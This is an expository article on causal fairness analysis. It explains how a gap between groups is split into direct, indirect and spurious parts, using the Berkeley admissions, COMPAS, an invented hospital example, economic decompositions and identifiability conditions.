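# Splitting group disparities into direct, indirect and spurious causal parts, for differences, ratios and survival outcomes

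## Background: a gap between groups and the causal graph behind it

Causal fairness analysis is a family of statistical methods for explaining why two groups that differ in race, sex or another protected attribute also differ in some outcome, such as getting a job, reoffending or dying in hospital. The analyst takes the gap between the groups' average outcomes and divides it among the routes that could have produced it. A route may be direct, as when an employer prefers men. It may be indirect, as when sex influences what people train for and the training influences whether they get the job. It may also be spurious, as when one group happens to be older and age affects the outcome, although sex or race didn't cause the difference in age. The methods belong to causal inference, the part of statistics that studies what would happen if something were different. Much of the recent work comes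 from computer scientists concerned about automated decisions, but the mathematics is the same whether a person or a program decides.

### The Berkeley admissions

The standard example is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, which Peter Bickel and two colleagues analysed in *Science* in 1975. Over the whole campus, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied, and the university admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women. In the six largest departments the gap was wider. University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives their figures:

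| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |

Together, the six departments admitted about 44.5% of the men and 30.3% of the women, a gap of 14 percentage points. Yet four of the six admitted women at a higher rate than men, and department A did so by a wide margin. Men and women differed in where they applied. Just over half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to A or B, which admitted more than 60% of applicants of either sex. According to the University of Pennsylvania calculation, 39% of men and 43% of women would have been admitted if both had applied to the departments in the same proportions, reversing the gap.

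Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, boil the case down to a toy model of two lines. Let X be 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, let D be 1 for a science department and 0 for arts and humanities, and let Y be 1 for an applicant who gets in:

P(D = 1) = 0.5 + 0.2·X

P(Y = 1) = 0.1 + 0·X + 0.7·D

Half of the women and 70% of the men apply to science. Science admits 80% of its applicants and the arts 10%, regardless of sex, because the coefficient on X in the second line is zero. The women's overall admission rate is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45%, and the men's is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59%. The difference of 14 points equals 0.2 × 0.7, the effect of sex on department times the effect of department on admission. The model describes Berkeley only crudely, since its admission rates are too high and differ too much between the two departments, but it shows that a gap of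 this size can arise without a direct effect of sex.

In an alternative model, the first line stays the same and the second becomes P(Y = 1) = 0.45 + 0.14·X. The committee now ignores the department and favours men directly, but it still admits 45% of women and 59% of men.

### The total disparity and its silence about causes

Write x0 for the group that serves as the starting point and x1 for the group compared with it; at Berkeley these are women and men. The total disparity is the difference between the two groups' average outcomes:

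E[Y | X = x1] − E[Y | X = x0]

Papers in this field call it the "total variation", or TV. When Y is 0 or 1, as with admission, each average is a proportion. The Berkeley gap can also be expressed as a ratio: the men's admission rate was nearly one and a half times the women's. However, "total disparity" means the difference unless a ratio is specified.

The total disparity is not enough to identify the mechanism behind it. Plečko and Bareinboim show this in the general case of the toy model, where α is the coefficient for sex in the admission equation, λ the coefficient for sex in the department equation, and β the coefficient for department in the admission equation. The total disparity is then α + λβ. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of that sum but does not separate α from λβ. For the same reason, a disparity of zero does not rule out direct and indirect effects, since they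 can cancel. In *Fairness in Decision-Making*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2017) simulated a decision process with an outcome between 0 and 1, in which the direct and indirect parts were each about 0.8 in size but had opposite signs, and the total disparity was 0.009.

Recording each applicant's department distinguishes the toy model from its rival, because only in the toy model do applicants of the same sex face different admission rates in different departments. But even a complete table of sex, department and admission is not enough to determine whether the part of the gap that runs through departments is indirect or spurious. It is indirect if sex influences the choice of department, and spurious if department is a background factor that is merely correlated with sex. Both cases can produce the same table, so the analyst has to bring in a claim about what causes what.

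### Causal models, graphs and what would have happened

The usual way to state such a claim is with a structural causal model. It consists of observed variables, a function that produces each of them, unobserved background variables whose values arise outside the model, and a probability distribution over those background variables. One complete setting of the background variables represents one person. Once that setting is fixed, the functions, evaluated in order, determine every observed variable.

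In the Berkeley model, Plečko and Bareinboim give each applicant two background numbers between 0 and 1. U_D represents the applicant's inclination towards science, and U_Y represents the impression left at an interview. The applicant chooses science if U_D is below 0.5 + 0.2·X and is admitted if U_Y is below 0.1 + 0.7·D. For example, a woman with U_D = 0.6 and U_Y = 0.5 applies to the arts, because 0.6 is above the women's threshold of 0.5. The university then rejects her, because her U_Y of 0.5 is above the arts admission threshold of 0.1.

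A causal graph shows only which variables appear in each function of the model. It has an arrow from one variable to another if the first appears in the function for the second, so here there are arrows from sex to department and from department to admission. An analyst who does not know the functions would also add an arrow from sex to admission, since an arrow only allows for an influence and its coefficient may be zero. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that one variable has no direct effect on the other. A two-headed arrow means that two variables share some unobserved background influence. If unrecorded academic preparation affected both where people applied and whether they got in, a two-headed arrow would join department and admission.

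A potential outcome is the value a variable would take for a given person if another variable were set to a chosen value. We compute it by replacing the line of the model that produces X with a constant, keeping the person's background variables fixed, and running the model again. Y(x1) is the result when the constant is x1. For the woman above, setting X to "man" raises the threshold for science to 0.7. Her 0.6 is below it, so she applies to science, and she gets in because her 0.5 is below the required 0.8. Her Y(x0) is therefore 0 and her Y(x1) is 1. The model defines both values, so they have meaning even though no dataset contains both for one person and nobody proposes to assign people a sex.

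This comparison switches everything that depends on sex at once. A nested counterfactual separates the routes by letting sex take different values in different parts of the model. Y(x1, D(x0)) is the outcome if the admission decision treats the applicant as a man but her department is the one she would have chosen as a woman. This applicant would still apply to the arts, where the threshold is still 0.1, and she would be rejected. Y(x0, D(x1)) is the outcome if she applies to science, as she would have done as a man, but the committee treats her as a woman. In that case she is admitted, so the effect of sex on her rejection is entirely through her choice of department.

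### The standard fairness model

Real datasets have dozens of variables, and few analysts could defend an arrow, or the lack of one, for every pair. Zhang and Bareinboim therefore proposed a template with only four nodes, the standard fairness model, into which the variables go in bundles:

- X, the protected attribute;
- Z, the confounders, background variables that X does not cause but that go with it and affect the outcome;
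- W, the mediators, which X may influence and which affect the outcome;
- Y, the outcome.

Single-headed arrows run from X and Z to both W and Y, and from W to Y. A two-headed arrow joins X and Z. The template doesn't restrict the arrows within a bundle, so two confounders may influence each other in either direction. The Berkeley example fits the template with department as the only mediator and no confounders. Plečko and Bareinboim's fuller example is COMPAS, a program that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict whether people would reoffend within two years. X is race, Z contains age and sex, W contains juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge, and Y is a high-risk classification. Non-White people received this classification 9 percentage points more often than White people.

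The two-headed arrow is there because race does not cause age and age does not cause race, yet the racial groups in a dataset may differ in average age through migration, birth rates or how people entered the data. For some variables a single arrow from Z to X would make sense, and Zhang and Bareinboim draw one in their figure, noting that a plain correlation would serve equally well. They illustrate the spurious route with an invented company that hires only applicants with higher education, in a society where education makes people less religious. Believers get fewer jobs, but the whole disparity is spurious because changing a person's belief would not change their schooling or their job prospects. Here the average of Y among believers differs from the average of Y if everyone were made a believer. In the Berkeley model, which has no confounders, the two averages are equal.

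The graph has no arrow from X to Z, from W to Z, or out of Y. Its only two-headed arrow joins X and Z, so it assumes that no other pair, such as the attribute and the mediators or the mediators and the outcome, shares an unrecorded cause. This is a strong assumption. The data cannot refute the graph because, as Zhang and Bareinboim point out, it implies no independence between its four nodes and so fits any joint distribution of them. Sorting variables into bundles therefore requires knowledge of the subject, which can classify similar variables differently in different settings. Plečko and Bareinboim mention zip code as a typical confounder, but in the invented company the applicant's home address is a mediator, because believers choose to live near their places of worship.

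### One quantity with three switches

Almost everything that follows from the template can be written with a single expression:

ψ(a, b, c) = E[ Y(a, W(b)) | X = c ]

This is the average outcome if the attribute has value a on the direct path, the mediators take the values they would have under b, and the people are those actually in group c, with that group's ages and other background characteristics. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, writes the same quantity as ψ, with the attribute set separately on the direct, indirect and spurious paths.

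In the COMPAS example, let x0 be White and x1 non-White. Then ψ(x1, x0, x0) is the share of White people whom the program would classify as high-risk if it treated them as non-White but their offences and charges stayed the same. ψ(x1, x1, x0) is the share of White people it would classify as high-risk if it treated them as non-White and their offences and charges also changed to what they would have been if these people were non-White. In both cases, their ages and the mix of men and women stay the same.

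With two groups there are eight such values. Two of them come directly from the data: ψ(x0, x0, x0) is the average in group x0, and ψ(x1, x1, x1) is the average in group x1. The total disparity is the second minus the first. If we switch a, b and c from x0 to x1 one at a time, the changes in ψ are the direct, indirect and spurious parts of that disparity. Rival explanations differ in the mixed values, where a, b and c are not all the same. In the Berkeley toy model, ψ(x1, x0, x0) is 45%, the women's actual rate, because treating women as men at the point of decision changes nothing. In the rival model it is 59%.

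### Where the idea comes from

Splitting an effect by its routes goes back to path analysis, which Sewall Wright developed in the 1920s for linear models. One multiplies the coefficients along each route, as with 0.2 × 0.7 above, and adds up the products. This method does not work in general when the size of one influence depends on the level of another variable. In 1992, the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland proposed a definition without that restriction, which they called the "pure direct effect". According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Judea Pearl later adopted their definition and renamed it the "natural direct effect".

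Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) defines natural direct and indirect effects and illustrates them with sex discrimination in hiring. The natural direct effect is the change in men's hiring if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women. The natural indirect effect is the change if men had women's qualifications but employers still treated them as men. "Natural" contrasts with holding the mediator at one fixed level for everybody. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, which works only together with aspirin. The drug has an effect if the aspirin is fixed at a nonzero dose, but its natural direct effect on this patient is zero, because the patient would take no aspirin without the drug. An indirect effect has no fixed-level version, because no variable can be held constant to block the direct path.

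Pearl's effects divide up what X causes, but a gap between groups also contains differences that X does not cause. Zhang and Bareinboim extended the scheme to cover these in a paper at the 2018 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. They measured the direct and indirect effects among people who actually belong to a given group, defined a spurious effect, and proved that the three together account exactly for the total disparity, whatever the functions in the model. They called this result the causal explanation formula. Plečko and Bareinboim built a general theory around it in a work first posted in 2022 and published as a monograph in 2024, and supplied an R package, *faircause*, for estimating the parts from data.

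## Splitting a difference into three parts

Shorten x0 and x1 to 0 and 1, so that ψ(1,0,0) means ψ(x1, x0, x0). The three switches then form a chain from ψ(0,0,0), the average in group x0, to ψ(1,1,1), the average in group x1:

direct part = ψ(1,0,0) − ψ(0,0,0)

indirect part = ψ(1,1,0) − ψ(1,0,0)

spurious part = ψ(1,1,1) − ψ(1,1,0)

Adding the three lines cancels ψ(1,0,0) and ψ(1,1,0) and leaves ψ(1,1,1) − ψ(0,0,0), the total disparity. The sum would be right even if the analyst got both middle values wrong, so it is no evidence that the causal graph is right. The analyst also chooses the order of switching, and a different order can give parts of different sizes.

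### A worked example

Take an invented hospital that records which patients die within a year of admission. X is the patient's group, Z is 1 for an older patient and W is 1 for a patient who arrives severely ill. The risk of death is

P(Y = 1) = 0.05 × 1.5^X × 2^Z × 3^W

A younger patient from group x0 who is not severely ill has a risk of 5%. Belonging to group x1 multiplies the risk by 1.5, being older doubles it, and severe illness triples it. Severe illness affects 20% of patients under x0 and 40% under x1, whatever their age. Half of group x0 and a fifth of group x1 are older.

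Because severity does not depend on age here, the average risk is 0.05 times the average severity factor times the average age factor. The average severity factor is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 under x0 and 1.8 under x1. The average age factor is 1.5 in group x0 and 1.2 in group x1.

| Value | Direct factor | Severity factor | Age factor | One-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ(0,0,0) | 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 10.5% |
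| ψ(1,0,0) | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 15.75% |
| ψ(1,1,0) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 20.25% |
| ψ(1,1,1) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 16.2% |

The gap is 5.7 percentage points. If the patients of group x0 kept their ages and illnesses but faced the direct factor of group x1, their risk would rise by 5.25 points, which is the direct part. Giving them the illnesses they would have had under x1 adds 4.5 points, the indirect part. Replacing them with the actual patients of group x1, who are younger, subtracts 4.05 points, the spurious part.

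Age therefore hides much of the difference. If group x1 had the age mix of group x0, its risk would be 9.75 points higher than group x0's, not 5.7. Percentages are a poor way to report such a split because the parts can have opposite signs. Here the direct part is 92% of the gap, the indirect part is 79% and the spurious part is −71%, so the 92% wrongly suggests that the direct part is nearly all of the gap.

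### The minus signs in the published formula

Plečko and Bareinboim write the same split with "x-specific" effects, meaning effects averaged over people who share a value of X. With arrows in place of their subscripts, and TV for the total disparity, the formula is

TV = x-DE(x0→x1 | x0) − x-IE(x1→x0 | x0) − x-SE(x1→x0)

The minus signs look as though indirect and spurious effects reduce the disparity. In fact they only undo a reversal. As Plečko explains, the direct effect measures a change from x0 to x1, while the other two measure the change back from x1 to x0. In terms of ψ:

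- x-DE(x0→x1 | x0) = ψ(1,0,0) − ψ(0,0,0), here +5.25 points;
- x-IE(x1→x0 | x0) = ψ(1,0,0) − ψ(1,1,0), here −4.5 points;
- x-SE(x1→x0) = ψ(1,1,0) − ψ(1,1,1), here +4.05 points.

The formula gives 5.25 − (−4.5) − 4.05 = 5.7. Readers of a published indirect or spurious effect have to check whether its sign has already been flipped. One of Plečko and Bareinboim's lecture slides mistakenly puts a plus sign before the spurious effect, which would make the hospital's gap 13.8 points.

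Flipping the sign of a reversed effect does not generally give the forward effect. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, define the indirect effect forwards, with the direct path held at x0. They then need the reversed version to make the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect of X, except in linear models, where the forward version also works. In the hospital's model, which is not linear, raising severity adds 3 points when the direct path stays at x0 and 4.5 points once the direct factor of 1.5 is in place.

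### Whose average?

The direct and indirect parts above are averages over group x0. Pearl's natural direct and indirect effects are averages over the whole population, so they also depend on the groups' relative sizes. If the hospital's two groups are the same size, 35% of all patients are older and the age factor is 1.35. The natural direct effect is then about 4.7 points, and the natural indirect effect, with its sign flipped, is about 4.1 points.

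These two effects no longer connect the observed averages, because neither group has the age mix of the whole population. The chain needs an extra step, which Plečko and Bareinboim show in their slides. In the hospital, a spurious step first lowers the risk from the 10.5% observed in group x0 to 9.45%, the risk if everybody were in x0. The risk then rises to about 14.2% and 18.2% as the direct and indirect paths switch, and a second spurious step lowers it to the 16.2% observed in group x1.

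The natural direct effect also changes with the sizes of the groups, even if the way the hospital treats patients stays the same. It would be 5.1 points if group x1 made up a tenth of the patients and 4.3 points if it made up nine tenths. The x-specific direct part is 5.25 points in either case.

A population average can be zero even when there is an effect within groups. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a start-up that hires younger men 20 percentage points more often than younger women with the same education, and older women 20 points more often than older men. Half of the applicants are older, so the two gaps cancel and the natural direct effect is zero. But sex and age are correlated, and only about 41% of the women are older. Averaged over the women alone, being treated as a man would raise the chance of being hired by 3.6 points. Averaged over the men, being treated as a man rather than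 a woman lowers it by the same amount.

Only a breakdown by age shows that the 3.6-point figure mixes effects of +20 and −20. If the direct effect is zero at every age, then under the standard fairness model it is zero within each group, and if it is zero within each group, it is zero overall. The reverse is not true in either case, which is why Plečko and Bareinboim call the finer measures more "powerful".

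Analyzing subgroups of Z separately cannot replace the split, however, because the gap within a subgroup has no spurious part. Among the hospital's younger patients the gap is 6.5 points, 3.5 direct and 3 indirect. Among the older ones it is 13 points, 7 direct and 6 indirect. Both gaps are larger than the overall gap of 5.7 points, so no weighted average of them can equal it. Weighting the subgroups by the age mix of group x0 gives the direct part of 5.25 points and the indirect part of 4.5, and the spurious part accounts for the rest. With many confounders, the subgroups also become too small for reliable estimates.

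An analyst can also average an effect over people who share a value of a mediator, such as education. In a second version of the start-up example, the firm favours men by 10 points unless the applicant's education level is 20 or more, on a scale with a mean of 14. The direct effect is about 9 points on average but zero among the most educated. The firm could truthfully say that it does not discriminate among highly educated applicants while still discriminating against most women.

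The sorting of variables into Z and W matters more than any of these choices. Berarducci and colleagues computed population-level effects of sex on low income, meaning $50,000 a year or less, in a well-known extract of US census data. With education as the confounder and working hours as the mediator, the rate of low income was about 19 percentage points higher for women than for men, and about 16 of those points were direct. When they instead used family relationship and native country as confounders, and hours and occupation as mediators, 16.8 points of a 17.4-point gap were spurious, and the total effect of sex was half a point. They attribute this disparity mainly to confounding by relationship. That is hard to accept, because the relationship variable includes the values "husband" and "wife" and so partly records sex itself. Education is also a doubtful confounder, because a person's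 sex can influence their schooling.

### Explained and unexplained parts in economics

Social scientists were dividing up group gaps long before causal graphs. The usual tool is the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which dates to a 1955 paper by Evelyn Kitagawa and 1973 papers on wages by Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder. The analyst fits a separate regression of the outcome in each group. Jackson and VanderWeele (2017), in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, set out the version in which the "explained" part is the difference between the groups' average characteristics, multiplied by group x1's coefficients. The "unexplained" part is the difference between the groups' intercepts, plus the difference between their coefficients multiplied by group x0's average characteristics. Economists usually attribute the unexplained part to discrimination.

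Suppose the hospital analyst uses age and severity as explanatory variables, in regressions flexible enough to fit the risks exactly. Applying the regression for group x1 to the patients of group x0 gives 15.75%, which is ψ(1,0,0). The unexplained part is then 5.25 points and equals the direct part. The explained part is only 0.45 points because it adds an indirect part of +4.5 to a spurious part of −4.05, so the analyst might wrongly conclude that age and severity hardly matter. The regressions treat all explanatory variables alike, and only the causal graph shows that X influences severity but not age.

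The match also depends on the form of the regression. A regression with the usual linear terms for age and severity, and no interaction between them, leaves out how each multiplies the other's effect. With the same data, it gives −4.05 points for age and +3.6 for severity. The explained part changes sign, to −0.45, and the unexplained part grows to 6.15.

So the unexplained part equals the direct part if the assumptions of the standard fairness model hold and the regressions include all of Z and W, have the right form and use the weights above. Jackson and VanderWeele call causal readings of the decomposition "highly questionable" when analysts ignore other factors that might affect both the explanatory variables and the outcome.

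### Equalising a variable between the groups

Jackson and VanderWeele start from an intervention rather than a route, asking how much of a gap would remain if one group were given the other group's distribution of some variable. Their data come from a US survey of men who were 14 to 22 years old in 1979. In 2006 or 2007, the logarithm of the hourly wage was on average 0.41 lower for the Black men than for the white men, which means their wages were about a third lower. The variables to equalise are childhood socioeconomic status (Z) and scores on a military aptitude test (W).

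| Equalised between Black and white men | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood status | −0.41 | −0.30 |
| Test scores, among men of the same childhood status | −0.30 | −0.11 |
| Childhood status and test scores | −0.41 | −0.11 |
| Test scores alone | −0.41 | −0.14 |

Because these figures come from linear models, the upper rows give the three-part split. Equalising childhood status removes the spurious part, −0.11. Equalising test scores among men of the same childhood status removes the indirect part, −0.19. The remaining gap, −0.11, is the direct part. Without linear models, the rows still match the three parts, provided the analyst averages the indirect part over the childhood status of the white men.

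The bottom row does not correspond to any of the three parts. Equalising test scores alone would remove 0.27 of the gap, well over the indirect part of 0.19, because a poor childhood also lowers test scores. The estimate of the remaining gap is imprecise, however, with a standard error of 0.10. The split counts the route from childhood through test scores to wages as spurious because it does not start from race, but a policy that equalised the scores would block that route too. The indirect part is therefore not a forecast of what a policy aimed at the mediator would achieve. The result also depends heavily on how the mediator is measured. Equalising test scores would remove 66% of the wage gap, compared with only 27% for equalising years of education.

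In the hospital, severity does not depend on age, so this complication disappears. Giving group x1 the severity of group x0 would lower its risk from 16.2% to 12.6%, a fall of 3.6 points. The indirect part is still different, at 4.5 points, because it is calculated for the older patients of group x0, for whom severe illness adds more risk.

### Prevalence, effect and selection

Yu and Elwert (2023), in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, single out one intermediate variable with two values, which they call the treatment D, and ask in what ways it contributes to the gap. Let τ be the effect of the treatment on one person and Y⁰ the person's outcome without it. For an advantaged group a and a disadvantaged group b, the observed gap is the sum of four components:

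- baseline: E_a(Y⁰) − E_b(Y⁰), the gap if nobody were treated;
- prevalence: E_b(τ) × [E_a(D) − E_b(D)], from unequal rates of treatment;
- effect: E_a(D) × [E_a(τ) − E_b(τ)], from unequal average effects;
- selection: Cov_a(D, τ) − Cov_b(D, τ), from differences in who gets treated.

The covariance is positive when the people with the largest effects are the most likely to receive the treatment. Two groups with equal treatment rates and equal average effects can still have different outcomes if one distributes the treatment at random and the other gives it to those who benefit most. Yu and Elwert apply their decomposition to college graduation and the incomes of children from richer and poorer families, and find that selection plays a part that earlier decompositions had overlooked.

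In the hospital example, severe illness can serve as the "treatment", with x1 as the disadvantaged group. The baseline component then accounts for 1.5 percentage points of extra deaths in that group, prevalence for 3.6, effect for 0.6 and selection for zero. Because there is no selection, the prevalence component equals the reduction in the disparity that Jackson and VanderWeele's intervention on severity would bring.

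Now suppose severe illness in group x1 affects all of the older patients and a quarter of the younger ones. The overall rate is still 40%, but the group's risk rises from 16.2% to 18%, and the extra 1.8 points come from selection. Randomly reassigning severity at group x0's rate would lower the risk to 12.6%, as before. That 5.4-point drop combines prevalence and selection, which is Yu and Elwert's main criticism of the approach.

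Their components match direct and indirect effects only under strong conditions, including that nothing confounds group membership with the treatment or the outcome. Age is such a confounder in the hospital. If nobody were severely ill, the risk would be 9% in group x1 and 7.5% in group x0. The baseline of 1.5 points is the difference between these risks, so it combines the higher direct risk of group x1 with the effect of its lower age.

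Yu and Elwert object that mediation analysis divides up the effect of belonging to a group when the question is usually about the observed gap, and that for race or sex such an effect may not be well defined. The first objection does not apply to the three-part split, whose spurious part accounts for the difference between the effect and the gap. The second does, because ψ(1,0,0) refers to patients of one group as if they belonged to the other. Yu and Elwert's method requires causal assumptions only about the treatment, and Jackson and VanderWeele's only about the variables it equalises. But neither method separates the direct effect of group membership from everything else that its chosen variables leave unexplained.

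## What must be assumed to compute the parts, and how far pathways can be separated

The mixed values of ψ are averages that nobody has observed. No hospital has patients whom it treats as members of group x1 but who have the ages and illnesses of group x0. Even so, ψ(1,0,0) came out at 15.75% in the hospital example, using only death rates, illness rates and ages that a hospital could record. The calculation relied on this formula:

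ψ(a, b, c) = Σ_z Σ_w E[Y | X = a, Z = z, W = w] × P(W = w | X = b, Z = z) × P(Z = z | X = c)

The outcomes come from group a, the mediators from group b and the confounders from group c. For ψ(1,0,0), the analyst takes the mix of ages and illnesses in group x0 and applies the death rates of group x1:

| Patients | Share of group x0 | Risk in group x1 | Share × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, not severely ill | 40% | 7.5% | 3.00% |
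| Younger, severely ill | 10% | 22.5% | 2.25% |
| Older, not severely ill | 40% | 15% | 6.00% |
| Older, severely ill | 10% | 45% | 4.50% |
| All | 100% | | 15.75% |

The formula produces a number from any dataset, whether or not that number equals ψ. A quantity is "identifiable" if the assumptions and the distribution of the data leave only one possible value for it. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the direct, indirect and spurious parts are identifiable under the standard fairness model. They also prove that arrows inside the Z and W bundles do not change the formula, so the analyst does not need to know whether juvenile offences influence later ones.

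### From the definition to the formula

The derivation starts from the definition, E[Y(a, W(b)) | X = c], and has six steps. Below, c, z and w stand for X = c, Z = z and W = w.

1. Average over the confounders: Σ_z E[Y(a, W(b)) | c, z] P(z | c). This is only arithmetic.
2. Within each z, sort people by the mediator value they would have under b. The average becomes Σ_w E[Y(a, w) | W(b) = w, c, z] P(W(b) = w | c, z). This is also arithmetic, because Y(a, W(b)) is the same as Y(a, w) for anyone whose W(b) is w.
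3. Remove the condition W(b) = w from the outcome term, leaving E[Y(a, w) | c, z]. This step needs *cross-world independence*: among people with the same X and Z, the mediators they would have under b must carry no information about the outcome they would have under a with the mediators set to w.
4. Replace c with a in the outcome term and with b in the mediator term. This requires that X shares no hidden cause with W or Y beyond what Z captures. People with the same confounders then have the same potential outcomes on average, whichever group they belong to.
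5. Add the condition W = w to the outcome term, giving E[Y(a, w) | a, z, w]. This requires that W and Y share no hidden cause, so that people who happen to have mediator value w are not unusual in any other way that matters.
6. Replace potential values with recorded ones. A person from group a with mediator value w has the outcome Y(a, w), and a person from group b has the mediators W(b). This assumption, called "consistency", turns the two terms into E[Y | a, z, w] and P(w | b, z).

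The analyst also needs *overlap* between the groups. Every combination of confounders found in group c must also occur in group b, and every combination of confounders and mediators that receives weight must also occur in group a. Otherwise the formula includes an average over an empty cell, which is undefined.

### Which assumptions an experiment could check

An experiment could test for a hidden common cause of the mediator and the outcome. If Berkeley had assigned some applicants to departments at random, it could have compared their admission rates with those of applicants of the same sex who chose the same departments. A difference would have been evidence of a hidden cause, such as academic preparation.

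Nobody can assign race or sex in this way, as Plečko and Bareinboim acknowledge, but experimenters can assign what a decision-maker sees. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) cites studies in which researchers send out résumés that are identical except for the name, which is either typically white or typically Black. Such a study measures the direct path for the résumés it uses, but it cannot show whether race and qualifications share a hidden cause.

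Cross-world independence is harder to test because it concerns one person under two values of X. Suppose half of the patients in each group carry a certain gene. In group x0, only the carriers arrive severely ill, and nobody dies. In group x1, half of the patients arrive severely ill regardless of the gene, and the severely ill carriers die. Assigning severity at random within either group would give the same death rates as the records, so an experimenter would find no confounding. The formula gives ψ(1,0,0) as 25%, because half of group x0 is severely ill and half of the severely ill in group x1 die. But the severely ill patients in group x0 are all carriers. If they were treated as members of group x1, all of them would die, so the true value is 50%.

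The standard fairness model allows no hidden common cause of severity and death, so it excludes this gene. In that model, cross-world independence follows from the graph and is not an additional assumption. But no experiment that assigns group and severity could show that the graph is wrong.

One way around the problem is to split the treatment into components. Nabi and Shpitser give the example of smoking, which consists of smoke and nicotine. If smoke causes lung cancer and nicotine affects health by other routes, a nicotine patch gives people a smoker's nicotine and a non-smoker's cancer risk, so the nested counterfactual corresponds to a real treatment. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory of mediation that avoids cross-world quantities and makes claims that future randomised trials could test. The name on a résumé is a comparable component of race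 or sex, because it can influence the employer without changing the applicant's schooling. Such a component is harder to think of for a patient's sex, which may affect survival through both biology and how doctors respond.

### Thin overlap and hidden causes

Overlap is the only assumption the data can check directly. If group x1 had no patients who were both older and severely ill, the data would give no death rate for the last row of the table. The true rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so ψ(1,0,0) could be anywhere between 11.25% and 21.25%, and the direct part between 0.75 and 10.75 points. A regression would still return a single figure by extrapolating from other patients.

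Thin overlap causes a milder version of the same problem. In an invented example from Nabi and Shpitser, half of the job applicants are men, and 99% of the men but only 1% of the women have a past conviction. Employers hire 6.0% of applicants with convictions and 5.2% of those without, which looks like a slight preference for people with convictions. If convictions were assigned at random, employers would hire 3.5% of those with convictions and 12.5% of those without. This reversal depends largely on the 20% hiring rate among men without convictions, and a sample of 1,000 men would include only about ten such men.

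Hidden causes do different amounts of damage depending on which variables share them. Plečko and Bareinboim add them to the standard fairness model one pair at a time:

| Variables sharing a hidden cause | Spurious part | Direct and indirect parts |
|---|---|---|
| W and Y | still identifiable | only their sum, unless a finer graph of W helps |
| Z and Y | not identifiable, unless a finer graph of Z helps | same |
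| X and W | not identifiable, unless a finer graph of W helps | same |
| Z and W | not identifiable, unless finer graphs of both help | same |
| X and Y | not identifiable | not identifiable |

A finer graph separates a bundle into its variables and draws the arrows between them. This can help if the hidden cause affects only some of those variables, although the formula may then change. Suppose the hospital does not record frailty, which makes patients more likely to arrive severely ill and to die. If frailty is equally common in both groups at each age, the spurious part of −4.05 points and the combined direct and indirect parts of 9.75 points are still correct, but the division of the 9.75 points into 5.25 and 4.5 is not.

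How people entered the dataset also matters. If inclusion depends only on the attribute and the confounders, the same formula holds, and Plečko and Bareinboim interpret the spurious part as an effect of selection. Hospital records are harder to handle because severity helps determine who is admitted. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) examines two well-known applications to the US census extract mentioned earlier, by Nabi and Shpitser and by Chiappa. It concludes that the data do not meet the conditions that would guarantee that the effects both rely on can be identified.

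### Several mediators and the recanting witness

The indirect part treats all mediators as one bundle, but an analyst may want to know which of them matters. Suppose the hospital records chronic illness (W1) as well as severity on arrival (W2), and chronic illness affects both severity and the risk of death. There are now four causal paths from group to death:

- X → Y
- X → W1 → Y
- X → W2 → Y
- X → W1 → W2 → Y

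Each arrow out of X can have its own switch. Let b1 be the value of X that chronic illness responds to, and b2 the value that severity responds to directly. The average outcome is then

Σ E[Y | a, z, w1, w2] × P(w2 | b2, z, w1) × P(w1 | b1, z) × P(z | c)

with the sum taken over z, w1 and w2. Nabi and Shpitser give this kind of formula for a whole population. Switching b2 alone gives the effect along X → W2 → Y, which is the part of the severity difference that chronic illness does not explain. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) lists the assumptions for recovering this path: overlap, no hidden common causes and cross-world independence. They are the same as before, but now they must also hold between the two mediators, and the analyst has to know which mediator comes first.

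Switching b1 gives the joint effect of the two paths that begin with X → W1. Separating these paths requires both the chronic illness a patient would have under x0 and the chronic illness the same patient would have under x1. This is because the effect along X → W1 → Y alone compares the patient's outcome under x0 with their outcome if death depended on the x1 value of chronic illness while severity depended on the x0 value.

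A small example shows why data cannot supply this. Suppose half of each group is chronically ill, the chronically ill, and only they, arrive severely ill, and patients die if and only if they have both conditions. Half of each group dies. If the same people would be chronically ill under either value of X, the death rate along the single path is still 50%, and the effect is zero. If instead the people who are chronically ill under x0 are exactly those who would be healthy under x1, nobody would combine chronic illness under x1 with the severity they would have had under x0, so nobody would die, and the effect is −50 points. Both cases produce the same records and would produce the same results in any experiment that assigned group, chronic illness or severity. In both, the two paths through chronic illness have a joint effect of zero.

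*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows when the effect along a chosen set of paths cannot be identified. Arrows on the chosen paths are marked open and the others blocked. The effect is not identifiable if some variable can be reached from X along an open path and then has both an open and a blocked path to the outcome. When no variables share hidden causes, this is the only obstacle. Such a variable is called a "recanting witness" because it would have to take its value under X = x1 for one path and its value under X = x0 for another.

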